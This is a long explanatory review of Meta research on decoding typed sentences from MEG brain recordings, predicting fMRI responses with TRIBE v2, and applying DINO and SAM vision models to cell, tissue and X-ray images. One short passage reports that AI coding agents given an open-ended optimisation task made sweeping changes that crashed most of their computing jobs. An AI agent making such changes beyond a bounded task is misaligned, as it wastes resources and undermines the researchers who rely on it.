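If the decoded text has 3 wrong characters and 1 missing character, and the true text has 20 characters, the character error rate (CER) is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. One sentence from the experiment was EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks"), which has 31 characters including spaces. From one volunteer's recording, the convolutional network alone produced EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII, which has 10 errors, a CER of 32%. Adding the transformer gave EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO, with 5 errors and a CER of 16%. After the language model's corrections, the output matched the correct sentence exactly, even though the volunteer had made two typing mistakes.

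The average character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. Among the MEG volunteers it ranged from 19% to 45%. The paper later appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* with slightly lower averages of 29% and 65%. EEG output at this level is rarely comprehensible, though EEG is the method that could most easily be used outside the laboratory.

Lévy and colleagues avoided splitting similar sentences between the training and test data, so the model could not score well by memorizing. But the experiment used only 128 different sentences, so a test set of a tenth of them has about 13. The CER was 68% on words that never occurred in the training data. Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist outside the project, nonetheless called the work "a real step in decoding" in Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*. That seems fair, since earlier systems of this type mostly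 had people stare at flickering lights or imagine moving a hand for minutes at a time.

### Version 2

The second version has far more data per person. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each as they typed about 22,000 sentences. This time the volunteers heard each sentence, paused and then typed it, again without seeing the text. All the recordings used MEG. The sentences were in English and much more varied than in the first version.

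Version 1 needed the exact time of every keystroke to know where to cut the signal, whereas version 2 takes the continuous recording. *Text Without Typing*, an article from the AI newsletter The Batch, describes its three parts:

- The encoder turns the recording into characters. It is a convolutional network followed by a conformer, which combines convolution with a transformer.
- The aligner groups the encoder's embeddings by word, using the spaces in the decoded text, and averages them. Its training pulls each average towards the embedding that a language model has for the correct word.
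- The language model is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It receives the decoded characters and the word embeddings and writes out the sentence. The team fine-tuned it separately for each volunteer and then averaged the changes.

A training method called connectionist temporal classification lets the encoder work without keystroke times. At each moment, the encoder outputs either a character or a blank. Software merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so the sequence "c c – a – – t t" becomes "cat". The training rewards any sequence that reduces to the right text, regardless of when each letter appears.

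The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words in the same way as CER counts characters, was 39%. For the best volunteer it was 22%. The fullest account of the scores is in The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*:

| System, on the same recordings | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28% | 55% |
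| Encoder with version 1's type of language model | 26% | 43% |
| Full version 2 | 31% | 39% |

For the best volunteer, 28% of the sentences were decoded perfectly and 47% had at most one wrong word, according to The Decoder. Meta says "more than half" had at most one wrong word.

Version 2 has a much harder task than version 1, because it works without keystroke times and on more varied sentences, so its CER of 31% doesn't imply a lack of progress. In the table, which allows the fairest comparison, replacing version 1's simple language model with Qwen and the word embeddings cut word errors by four percentage points, a useful but modest gain. Most of the improvement over version 1 probably comes from the new encoder and the extra data.

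In its announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), Meta instead compares version 2's word accuracy of 61% with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% seems to refer to a study that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), for which The Decoder gives word error rates of 92 to 94%. fMRI is a poor comparison for decoding typing because it measures blood oxygen, which changes over several seconds, while a typist presses a couple of keys every second.

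As the total amount of recordings grew from 20 to 90 hours, the encoder's CER fell from roughly 50% to roughly 25%. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data cuts the error by about the same number of points, here around 11 or 12. At that rate, two more doublings would bring the error almost to zero. The signal is too noisy for that to be plausible, so the gain per doubling will have to shrink, but it had not done so by 90 hours.

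For the median volunteer, training on everyone's recordings instead of only that person's own lowered the word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%. This is encouraging for patients, who may not be able to spend many hours in a scanner.

The team also had three AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite parts of the code and run experiments to lower the error rate. The agents found improvements when given a narrow task, and these worked for all nine volunteers and clearly beat a standard automatic search. When the task was open-ended, the agents made extensive changes that crashed most of their computing jobs. Engineers chose the final settings.

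Meta released the training code for both versions, and the Basque Center released the recordings from version 1. The announcement does not mention releasing version 2's recordings or trained weights. An outside laboratory can therefore repeat the analysis behind version 1, whose model took about 12 hours to train on a single older graphics processor. To check the 39% figure, however, the laboratory would need its own MEG scanner and about 90 hours of volunteers' time.

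### Comparison with implants

Meta's claim that version 2 approaches accuracy that previously required brain surgery holds, at best, for some early implants. In the study by Jude and colleagues, two paralysed people, one with advanced ALS (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement) and one with a spinal cord injury, typed by attempting to move their fingers. One reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. Version 2's average error rate is about 24 times as high.

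The practical differences are just as large. The implant needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration, while version 2 needed ten hours of typing per person. Both patients used the implant at home, and it produced text in real time.

Meta calls version 2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder and The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) both report that it does not yet work in real time. Version 2 no longer needs keystroke times, which removes one obstacle. The remaining obstacle is that the language model reconstructs the sentence from the signal for the whole typing phase, so the user would have to finish typing before seeing any of it. The Next Web also writes that the current design needs to know when the user presses each key, but that limitation applied to version 1.

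### Is the signal really from the brain?

Software that decodes brain recordings can score well for reasons unrelated to the brain. The clearest recent example involves another FAIR method. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* describes the method, which identifies the words a person is listening to. The method takes a three-second window of signal from the start of each word and feeds all the windows in a sentence into one network.

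In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), Jayalath and Parker Jones, of the University of Oxford, showed that the overlap between the windows reveals how long each word lasted. If the next word starts 0.2 seconds later, its window contains the same signal shifted by 0.2 seconds, and a network can easily detect the shift. Short gaps suggest words like "the", so the network can make good guesses without using any brain activity.

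They tested this by replacing the MEG recordings with artificial signals that had no connection to the brain. Accuracy on the fifty most frequent words was 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.3% on real recordings. When they generated a separate artificial signal for each window, which removed the overlap, accuracy fell to 5.8%. When they decoded each word separately from real recordings, accuracy was 9.5%, so there was some information from the brain, but much less than the headline score suggested.

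Version 1 of Brain2Qwerty could have a similar flaw, since it also cuts overlapping windows and the gaps between keystrokes depend on the letters. But its convolutional network processes each window separately, so it can't compare neighbouring ones. With MEG, that network alone had a CER of 52% on correctly typed characters, whereas always guessing the most common character would be wrong about 86% of the time. Timing may have helped the full system, but it can't explain all of its accuracy. Version 2 should be safer, because it does not receive the keystroke times. Jayalath and Parker Jones note that this kind of leak doesn't arise when the decoder isn't given the start of each word.

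### Fingers rather than thoughts

The volunteers moved their fingers as they typed, and Brain2Qwerty's decoding depends mainly on the brain activity that goes with those movements. Several news reports nonetheless described the system as turning thoughts into text. TechRadar's *Meta can turn your thoughts into words typed on a screen*, for example, says it works out which keys a person is pressing "purely based on thought".

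Lévy and colleagues' analyses support this. When version 1 got a letter wrong, the key it predicted tended to be close to the correct one, with a correlation of 0.73 between distance and confusion. Software that had no information about hands sorted the convolutional network's embeddings into two groups, which matched the left and right halves of the keyboard. In a simpler test, left- and right-hand keystrokes were easiest to tell apart 40 milliseconds after the key press. By then the brain may already be receiving sensations from the moving finger, which a paralysed person would not have.

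Lévy and colleagues cite volunteers' typing errors as evidence that higher-level processes also contribute. Volunteers slowed down around their mistakes, and the decoder did worse on them, with a character error rate of 65% compared with 38% for correctly typed characters. This could reflect the brain detecting a conflict between the intended and actual key. But a clumsy movement could also produce a messier signal, so the argument for anything beyond movement is fairly weak.

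Heard speech, which involves no movement, is much harder to decode. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, includes an MEG study that also used ten hours of recordings per person and had a CER of 65.8% for heard sentences.

The immediate threat to mental privacy is smaller than headlines might suggest. Brain2Qwerty decodes text that a cooperative volunteer is typing inside a large scanner, and the training data for both versions included recordings from the people whose sentences were decoded. Neither experiment tested whether the system could recover words that someone was thinking but not typing.

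### How much the language model adds

In a sentence with many errors, the language model may supply words that the brain signal does not support. One volunteer in the version 2 study typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". The language model repairs small mistakes when the signal is clear but writes a fluent sentence about something else when the signal is poor. This explains why, in the table above, the full system gets more words right than the encoder alone but also more characters wrong.

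Zhang and colleagues reply that communication depends on meaning, so the word score and a separate score for meaning matter more than the character score. That is reasonable on average, but a listener can tell when a sentence is garbled and can't tell when it is fluent but false. Such an error would be a serious problem for a patient answering a doctor's question.

There is also evidence that the system's accuracy depends heavily on the brain signal. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), a paper on decoding speech from the face muscles, discusses a control from the version 2 study in which the language model received only the encoder's characters, without the word embeddings. This lowered the word error rate by about six points compared with the encoder alone, while the full system lowered it by 16. Since the word embeddings come from the MEG recording, roughly ten of the 16 points depend on information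 from the recording that the decoded characters had lost. Madishetty also reports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the encoder matters most.

In a similar comparison in Version 1, the EEG and MEG systems used the same language model, but the EEG system's CER was twice as high, so the language model could not make up for a poor signal. A more direct test would be to run the complete system on blank or mismatched recordings, as *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) does for its own decoder. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from the language model.

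### From healthy typists to patients

Everyone in both Brain2Qwerty studies was healthy and could type. The people who most need such a system cannot move or speak, so they cannot provide ten hours of typing to train it. Lévy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that version 1's approach might suit people with degenerative diseases who can still move their hands. Fully paralysed patients, they say, would need a task based on imagined typing, or a model that works on new people without training on their keystrokes.

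The implant results give some grounds for hope, because Jude and colleagues' patients only attempted to move their fingers and their motor cortex still produced signals clear enough for accurate typing. But sensors outside the head might not detect those signals. In *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech*, Dash, Ferrari and Wang (2024) had seven healthy adults say "yes" or "no" during MEG recordings. A neural network identified the word they were saying 90% of the time, but the word they intended to say only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If typing showed a similar drop, version 2 would not be usable. No one seems to have tested Brain2Qwerty on a paralysed person yet.

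People who can still move a little have other options. Madishetty's system uses 31 sensors on the face and had a word error rate of 18.5% for one healthy person speaking aloud. That doesn't show it would work for patients either, but the equipment is far more portable than an MEG scanner.

The other big obstacle is the scanner, which is expensive, fills a room, and requires the user to keep still. Lévy and colleagues point to a newer magnetic sensor, the optically pumped magnetometer, which works at room temperature and can be worn on the head. Zhang and colleagues found that half of the scanner's sensors gave nearly the full accuracy, so a wearable device might not need hundreds of them. The researchers still need to show that Brain2Qwerty works with the new sensors on a person who is free to move.

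Jean-Rémi King, who leads the research, said in 2025, "I don't think there is a path for products because it's too difficult," according to Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*. Version 2 is a big enough improvement that he may now be more hopeful, but it removes only one of the main obstacles, the need to know when each key was pressed.

### TRIBE v2: predicting the brain's response

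TRIBE v2 takes a video, a sound recording or a text and predicts the fMRI signal of a person watching, listening to or reading it. The signal peaks about five seconds after the brain activity that causes it, so fMRI locates brain activity well but times it poorly.

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, built TRIBE v2 on three existing models, and left their weights unchanged. Llama 3.2 produces embeddings of the words, Wav2Vec-BERT of the sound and V-JEPA 2 of the video. TRIBE v2 combines these twice a second, and a transformer processes 100 seconds at a time. A final layer converts the result into a predicted signal, once a second, for 20,484 points on the surface of the brain. A related version covers 8,802 small volumes deeper inside.

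The data come from 720 people and more than 1,000 hours of scanning, nearly all from public datasets collected by other laboratories. The main training used recordings from only 25 of those people, who spent a combined 452 hours in scanners watching material such as the sitcom *Friends* or listening to podcasts. The recordings from the other 695 people, totaling 666 hours, were used to test whether the model works on new people.

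The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. In the best test dataset, the prediction's correlation with the group's average response was near 0.4, about twice that of a typical individual's scan. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a single scan contains a lot of noise, which averaging over 176 people removes. A correlation of 0.4 also means that the prediction accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the signal. Still, a model that predicts the group's response better than one real scan does could help researchers choose which films or sounds to use before they pay for scanner time.

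Fine-tuning the model for a new person takes at most an hour of that person's data. After fine-tuning, its predictions for that person were two to four times as good as those of a simpler linear model trained from scratch on the same person. An earlier version won the 2025 Algonauts competition against 262 other teams.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also used TRIBE v2 to repeat classic experiments by computer. They gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, and the predicted activity was strongest in the brain areas that decades of real experiments have linked to each. It also predicted that sentences activate the left side of the brain more strongly than lists of words do. These are good tests of whether the model works outside films and podcasts. But scientists already knew the answers, so the tests don't show that TRIBE v2 can discover anything. That would take a surprising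 prediction followed by a real experiment that confirmed it.

To save memory, TRIBE v2's software averages the video embedding over the whole picture, which discards most of the information about where things are. The brain's early visual areas map the visual field, with the left half of the scene on the right side of the brain. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging to reduce accuracy in these areas, but *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that they did not test for the map itself. They also did not test for the equivalent map of sound frequencies. TRIBE v2 models the brain as a passive viewer, so it cannot simulate someone making a decision or moving a hand.

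Meta published the model's weights, and other researchers started using them within months. *RABBiT* (2026) compares its own model with TRIBE v2 on recordings of people listening to stories. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) uses TRIBE v2 to generate artificial fMRI data for training a system that reconstructs the pictures people were looking at. This is a bold use, because TRIBE v2 learned from moving video and the study gives it three-second clips of still images. The audit also depends on being able to run the model on specially designed inputs.

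### NeuralSet: preparing the recordings

Before any of these models can be trained, researchers have to align the brain signal with what the volunteer was seeing, hearing or doing. Laboratories usually write their own software for this, and a small mistake, such as an offset of half a second, can ruin a study. *NeuralSet* (King, Bel and colleagues, 2026) presents a free Python package of the same name that does this alignment.

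It starts with a table of events. Each row has a type, a start time, a duration and a label for the recording it belongs to. One row might be a ten-minute MEG recording, and another might be the word "The", starting at 1.2 seconds and lasting half a second. The table holds no brain data, so a researcher can search and filter a huge dataset on a laptop.

The researcher then chooses extractors, which turn events into numbers. An MEG extractor filters the signal, and a text extractor runs each word through a language model to get its embedding. Finally, a segmenter cuts the recording into training examples. If the researcher asks for half a second of signal starting 0.1 seconds before each word, the example for "The" runs from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds and pairs that signal with the embedding of "The". NeuralSet loads the recordings only when a calculation needs them and saves the results so nobody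 has to repeat a slow step.

The same code works for EEG, MEG, fMRI, implanted electrodes and several other kinds of recording. Much of the signal processing comes from older open-source packages, such as MNE-Python and Nilearn, which King and colleagues say they want to complement rather than replace. One companion package downloads public datasets. Another, described in *NeuralBench* (2026), uses NeuralSet to test different models on the same recordings. An epilepsy project with one of Meta's medical partners also uses these tools.

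NeuralSet makes it easier to repeat an analysis exactly, but it can't catch every mistake. A few lines of NeuralSet code are enough to cut overlapping three-second windows around words, the design that caused the problem with the word decoder, and the software would not flag this as an error. To address the separate problem of scarce data, Meta has set up a $5 million fund for new open datasets of brain recordings.

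## Image studies and laboratory use: vision models on cells, tissue and X-ray scans

Images are much easier to collect than brain recordings. An automated microscope can photograph thousands of cells in a day, and any large hospital has years of X-rays on file. The bottleneck is expert time, because experts have to label each picture or trace the objects in it by hand. Meta's vision models reduce this work. DINO produces embeddings that a classifier can sort after only a few labelled examples, and SAM outlines the objects.

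Most of the evidence comes from retrospective studies, which test a model on existing images, often collected in another laboratory and for another purpose. Such studies are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with biology or disease.

### How DINO learns without labels

DINO trains two copies of one network, the student and the teacher. The student's target is the teacher's output for a different part of the same picture. Moutakanni, Couprie and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-DINO*, describe the training, which in outline repeats four steps:

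1. Software cuts several crops out of one image, some large and some small, and randomly changes details such as brightness.
2. The teacher receives only large crops, and the student receives both sizes. Each network divides its crop into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and compares the patches with one another. It then outputs a score for each of 65,536 unnamed categories.
3. The software adjusts the student's weights so that its scores for one crop move closer to the teacher's scores for another.
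4. It moves each of the teacher's weights a tiny step towards the student's.

The last step follows a simple formula:

new teacher weight = m × old teacher weight + (1 − m) × student weight

Suppose m is 0.99, and a weight is 2.00 in the teacher and 3.00 in the student. The teacher's new weight is 0.99 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 3.00, or 2.01. The teacher is therefore a running average of the student's recent versions, which makes it a steadier target than the student would be.

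A small crop of a dog photograph may show only an ear. Its scores have to match those for the whole dog, so over millions of pictures the student learns which ears go with which animals. Crops of different brightness must also get the same scores, so the network learns to ignore brightness. DINOv2 adds a penalty when different pictures get embeddings that are too close together, to stop the embeddings from all becoming alike. After training, researchers discard the category scores and keep the teacher's embeddings. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, uses the same basic method on a larger scale.

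### Why a few labels can be enough

A researcher with a new problem can freeze the network, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers. Two healthy cells have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3), and two diseased cells have (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). A simple classifier averages each group, giving (0.85, 0.2) for healthy and (0.15, 0.85) for diseased. A new cell at (0.3, 0.7) is 0.74 away from the healthy average and 0.21 away from the diseased one, so the classifier labels it diseased.

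Four labels were enough here because the network had already placed similar cells close together. A raw 224-by-224-pixel image contains about 50,000 numbers, and four examples cannot show which of them matter. In a real study, the embedding might have 2,048 numbers, so a classifier that sorts cells into 28 groups would have about 57,000 weights to learn, compared with around 300 million in the frozen network.

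The weakness of this approach is that the classifier depends entirely on how the embeddings group cells. If they group cells by the day they were photographed, a classifier trained on a few labels can look convincing but be useless.

### Cell-DINO and rare diseases

Wolfgang Pernice, an assistant professor in Columbia University's neurology department, looks for signs of disease in the appearance of patients' cells. He does this because genetic sequencing often can't settle whether someone has a rare disease, according to NVIDIA's summary of a talk he gave in 2024. He founded his laboratory in 2023, according to Columbia University's *Wolfgang Pernice, PhD*. Pernice and researchers at FAIR have adapted DINO to cell images in three models, Cell-DINO, DINO-BoC and FINO.

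The images come from fluorescence microscopy. A laboratory stains cells with dyes that stick to particular structures and glow in different colours, and the microscope takes a separate greyscale picture, or channel, for each colour. All three papers use the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection whose images have four channels, showing the nucleus, two other structures and one protein of interest. The main task is to identify where in the cell the protein is, from 28 possible locations.

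The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). If precision is 80% and recall is 50%, F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

For Cell-DINO, Moutakanni and colleagues trained separate models on separate collections of cell images. They compared Cell-DINO with two other methods of learning without labels, MAE and SimCLR. MAE hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in. SimCLR trains a network to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar embeddings for different images.

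| Task | Cell-DINO | SimCLR | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein location, images of many cells (F1) | 65.5 | 62.9 | 38.6 |
| Type of cell, images of many cells (F1) | 89.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Protein location, single cells (F1) | 78.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| Type of cell, single cells (F1) | 86.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| Which treatment a cell received (accuracy) | 29.4 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| How a drug works (area under precision–recall curve) | 7.67 | 6.82 | 6.53 |

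Cell-DINO has its largest advantage, and saves the most labelling, on single cells. With only 1% of the labels, it did 70% better at locating proteins than a network trained on labels alone, though that was a plain network without special tuning. Two public competitions on the same data offer a tougher comparison. Cell-DINO ranked in the top 8.8% of entries in one and the top 11.6% in the other, trailing the leading models by 1.4 and 7.7 points. Moutakanni and colleagues call these gaps negligible, but the 7.7-point gap is quite large.

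The last row of the table matters most for drug discovery, and its scores are low. Cell-DINO scored 7.67, where a perfect score would presumably be 100. SubCell, an existing cell model, scored effectively the same, at 7.65. Many drugs may not change the look of this one type of cancer cell, in which case no model could do well.

Training costs little by the standards of modern AI. The model for images of many cells took about 12 hours to train on 32 older Nvidia processors, which would cost less than $800 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

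### DINO-BoC: one channel at a time

Cell-DINO's networks accept a fixed number of channels, so a laboratory that uses three dyes can't use a model built for four. De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained DINO-BoC ("bag of channels") on single channels instead. To process an image with five channels, the software runs the network five times and joins the five embeddings end to end. DINO-BoC can therefore handle any combination of dyes, and the team could train it on 7.7 million images from several collections at once. The supplement to *Cell-DINO* recommends DINO-BoC to laboratories whose images don't have the number of channels that Cell-DINO's models accept.

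The disadvantage is that the network never compares one channel with another. Locating a protein requires this comparison, since a researcher has to see whether the protein's glow overlaps with the nucleus. On this task, DINO-BoC had an F1 of 61.7, below the 65.0 of a model trained only on the Human Protein Atlas with all four channels together. It still beat the 57.4 of Channel-ViT, a flexible design that compares channels.

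DINO-BoC also did well on JUMP-CP, a collection held out of its training. It correctly identified the treatment given to cells 45.2% of the time, against 39.4% for Channel-ViT and 44.3% for a fixed-channel model trained on JUMP-CP itself. But Channel-ViT reached 53.4% when trained on JUMP-CP alone, so a laboratory with plenty of its own images may do better by training a model on them.

De Lorenci and colleagues also tried the method on aerial and satellite images, where channels are wavelengths of light. On a test of recognizing sources of methane, DINO-BoC scored 78.1 with all channels, compared with 72.7 for the best earlier model. With the sharpest aerial images alone, a specialized model scored 83.7 and DINO-BoC scored 81.9.

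### When the images come from another laboratory

Cells in a microscopy study grow in batches that differ slightly in the freshness of the dye or the brightness of the lamp. If a laboratory photographed all of its patients' cells in March and all of its healthy cells in May, a classifier could score 100% by recognizing the batch instead of the disease. This risk is especially high with rare diseases, because patients are few and their samples arrive one at a time from different clinics.

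*Metadata-guided Consistency Learning for High Content Images* (2022) reports that DINO's embeddings grouped cell images by batch more than by biology. Moutakanni and colleagues found no evidence that Cell-DINO is less prone to this problem than other methods. When they left out a standard statistical correction for batches, Cell-DINO's score for drug mechanisms fell by 28%. The random brightness changes used in training don't solve the problem either, and *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

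The clearest measurement comes from the tests of DINO-BoC on CHAMMI, a public benchmark. In one group of tasks, a classifier had to say which of three treatments a cell had received, or whether it had received none:

- On new images like those in the training data, DINO-BoC's F1 was 90.5.
- On new plates from the same studies, it was 60.5.
- On plates from a different study, it was 25.8, roughly what guessing among four answers would give.

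HyperNet, a model trained with labels, fell even further, from 93.5 to 17.3, although the first score alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

Results in a new laboratory can be much better if researchers there label some of their own images. *Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains* (2026) applied a frozen DINO network, trained on the Human Protein Atlas, to another image collection, OpenCell. A new classifier trained on OpenCell's labels reached an F1 of 0.822, compared with 0.806 when the DINO network was itself trained on OpenCell. The embeddings transferred well, whereas the CHAMMI test required the classifier to transfer too. This is a good argument for releasing weights, because a laboratory could not retrain the last step of a finished diagnosis service on its own images.

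### FINO: learning from a laboratory's own records

In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) use information that laboratories already record, such as the antibody that carried the dye to the protein, the date or the angle of an X-ray. They start from a version of DINOv3 with about 300 million weights, which Meta trained to imitate a version with 7 billion. They then train it further on specialized images, adding a term to the error that training minimizes.

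For each antibody, FINO keeps a prototype, a running average of the embeddings of all images made with it. The extra term is small when an image is more similar to its own antibody's prototype than to the others:

extra error = −log [exp(s₁/τ) ÷ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)]

Here s₁ is the similarity to the correct prototype, s₂ onward are the similarities to the others, and τ sets how strict the comparison is. With three antibodies, similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a τ of 0.1, the extra error is only 0.05 if the first antibody is correct but 3.05 if the second is, and training then changes the weights much more. For recorded details that should not matter, such as the time of day, the software reverses the adjustment so that the embeddings contain less of that information.

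The table shows F1 for protein location and AUROC for chest X-rays. AUROC is the percent chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a certain finding than to a random one without it, so guessing would give 50.

| Method | Protein location (F1) | Chest X-rays (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen | 42.2 | 75.9 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with labels | 52.6 | 80.7 |
| DINOv3, further training without labels | 60.0 | 81.1 |
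| FINO | 61.2 | 81.7 |
| Specialized system from earlier work | 59.4 | 81.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary DINO training on relevant images. The laboratory's records add 1.2 points for cells and 0.6 for X-rays, though they add more for satellite images. FINO's benefit is clearer when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, or about 940 images, its F1 score for protein location was 50.9, compared with 29.3 for fine-tuning with labels.

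The cell result doesn't test whether FINO can correct batch effects by suppressing unwanted information, though the method seems suited to it. In the best setup for cells, Gardès and colleagues only encouraged the antibody information and suppressed nothing.

Meta has released weights for Cell-DINO and DINO-BoC. It has released the code for FINO, but according to the paper, laboratory policy prevents sharing the trained weights. An outside group can start from DINOv3 and repeat the training.

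In its November release, Meta says that the three models generate "unbiased representations" of cells. Nobody has to decide beforehand what to measure, but the batch affects the embeddings too much for them to be unbiased in the sense that matters for diagnosis. The three papers test the models on standard cell lines and public image collections, not on cells from patients with rare diseases, so they show that Pernice has useful tools but not yet that the tools can recognize a rare disease.

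Even a good benchmark score might not mean a model helps much with diagnosis. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it, and that one in 1,000 of the people tested has the disease. Among 10,000 people, the test would detect 9 of the 10 who are ill and wrongly flag about 500 others, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would have the disease. The test would be far more useful for patients whom doctors already strongly suspect of having it, but a benchmark with similar numbers of healthy and diseased cells would give the same score in both situations.

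### Tissue slides and chest X-rays

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue. UNI, a model from Faisal Mahmood's laboratory at Harvard, was an early sign that DINO could be useful for this work. The team trained it with the DINOv2 method on around 100 million small tiles cut from about 100,000 slides, and published it in 2024. Lauter's *Enabling AI for Medicine with Open Source AI Models* (2025) lists UNI among the medical uses of DINO, along with a model that the company Virgo trained on 1.75 million endoscopy videos. According to Meta's *Inspired by FAIR*, people have downloaded the Harvard group's two open pathology models more than a million times, and hundreds of studies have used them.

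In tissue studies, one slide yields thousands of tiles, and tiles from the same patient share that person's tissue and staining. Suppose a study has 50 patients with 1,000 tiles each and puts a random tenth of the tiles in the test set. Nearly every test tile then has about 900 tiles from the same patient in the training data, so a classifier can succeed by recognizing the patient instead of the cancer. Researchers avoid this by putting all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. X-ray studies need the same precaution because many hospital patients have several X-rays.

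Newer comparisons mostly favour models trained on medical images. In the table above, frozen DINOv3 trails the adapted versions by 4.8 to 5.8 points on chest X-rays. In *FleXray*, Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues present a model that outlines 60 anatomical structures in X-rays, and report that it outperforms general-purpose models. They offer it for research only, not for diagnosis. But a model trained on everyday photographs is still a valuable starting point. In a smaller version of the protein test, FINO scored 3.3 points higher when it started from DINOv3 than when it was trained from scratch.

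Adapting a model to one hospital's X-rays may help less with another's. Gardès and colleagues adapted DINOv3 to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, then tested the adapted model, FINO, on Stanford's CheXpert. With a new classifier trained on the Stanford images, FINO scored 88.0 against 87.0 for frozen DINOv3. The gain on the Boston images was nearly six points, although the two tests are not exactly alike.

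It is also hard to tell from these collections whether a model would improve care. Their labels come mainly from the reports radiologists wrote at the time, so a model gets a perfect score by agreeing with those reports, and the score can't show whether it finds anything the radiologists missed. A model may score well by spotting things any doctor would see, such as a large pool of fluid. To find out whether patients benefit, a hospital would have to give the model to some doctors and not others, then compare their diagnoses and their patients' outcomes.

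### SAM 3: outlining objects on request

A DINO embedding can show that an image contains a certain kind of structure, but many scientists also need to know which pixels belong to it, so they can count objects or measure their size. Marking those pixels is called segmentation, and the marked pixels form a mask. According to Meta (2025), the first version of SAM segmented still images from clicks, the second could also follow an object through a video, and SAM 3 also accepts a word or an example as its prompt and finds every matching object. A biologist who would otherwise have to click on each of 500 cells could in principle segment them all with one prompt.

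SAM often needs further training for scientific images, because a word such as "xylem" rarely appears with everyday photographs. In Berkeley Lab's *how a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026), the lab's Alexander Hexemer said existing segmentation models "don't work well for scientific data."

*One-Shot Adaptive Segmentation For Scientific Images* (2026) proposes combining DINOv3 and SAM to avoid the extra training. A scientist outlines the structure in one image, and frozen DINOv3 computes an embedding for each patch inside the outline. Software then finds patches with similar embeddings in the next image and passes their positions to SAM as prompts. SAM draws the exact borders.

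### SYNAPS-I: X-ray scans at the national laboratories

The largest use of the two models in working laboratories is SYNAPS-I, a project that Berkeley Lab leads with four other US national laboratories (Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC). It is part of the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in late 2025 and the Department of Energy runs to speed up science with AI. NASA (2026) announced in July that it was joining.

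The laboratories operate large machines that produce very bright X-rays or beams of neutrons. Their detectors used to take one image every six seconds and can now take 100,000 a second, according to Meta, so scientists can't keep up with the analysis. About 60 researchers are working on SYNAPS-I.

The main demonstration concerns grapevines in a drought. Water moves through a vine in tiny tubes called xylem vessels, and when the plant dries out, air fills some of them. Scientists scanned drying leaf stalks at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source. Each scan is a three-dimensional image made of many slices, and someone has to mark the water-filled and air-filled vessels in them.

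The pipeline first reconstructs the slices from the raw X-ray data. SAM 3 then outlines individual vessels while, in parallel, DINOv3, with an added output layer, assigns every pixel to a tissue type. The last step combines the two outputs and deletes outlines where DINOv3 labeled the pixels as a different tissue. The team fine-tuned both models on its own scans.

In *AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes*, Chong, Abramov and colleagues (2026) score the tissue maps by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the model and the expert marked, divided by the area that at least one of them marked. With seven kinds of tissue, DINOv3 had an average IoU of 0.77. That rose to 0.80 when the team first fine-tuned the model on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. If the model and the expert each mark 100 pixels, an IoU of 0.80 means that about 89 of those pixels overlap.

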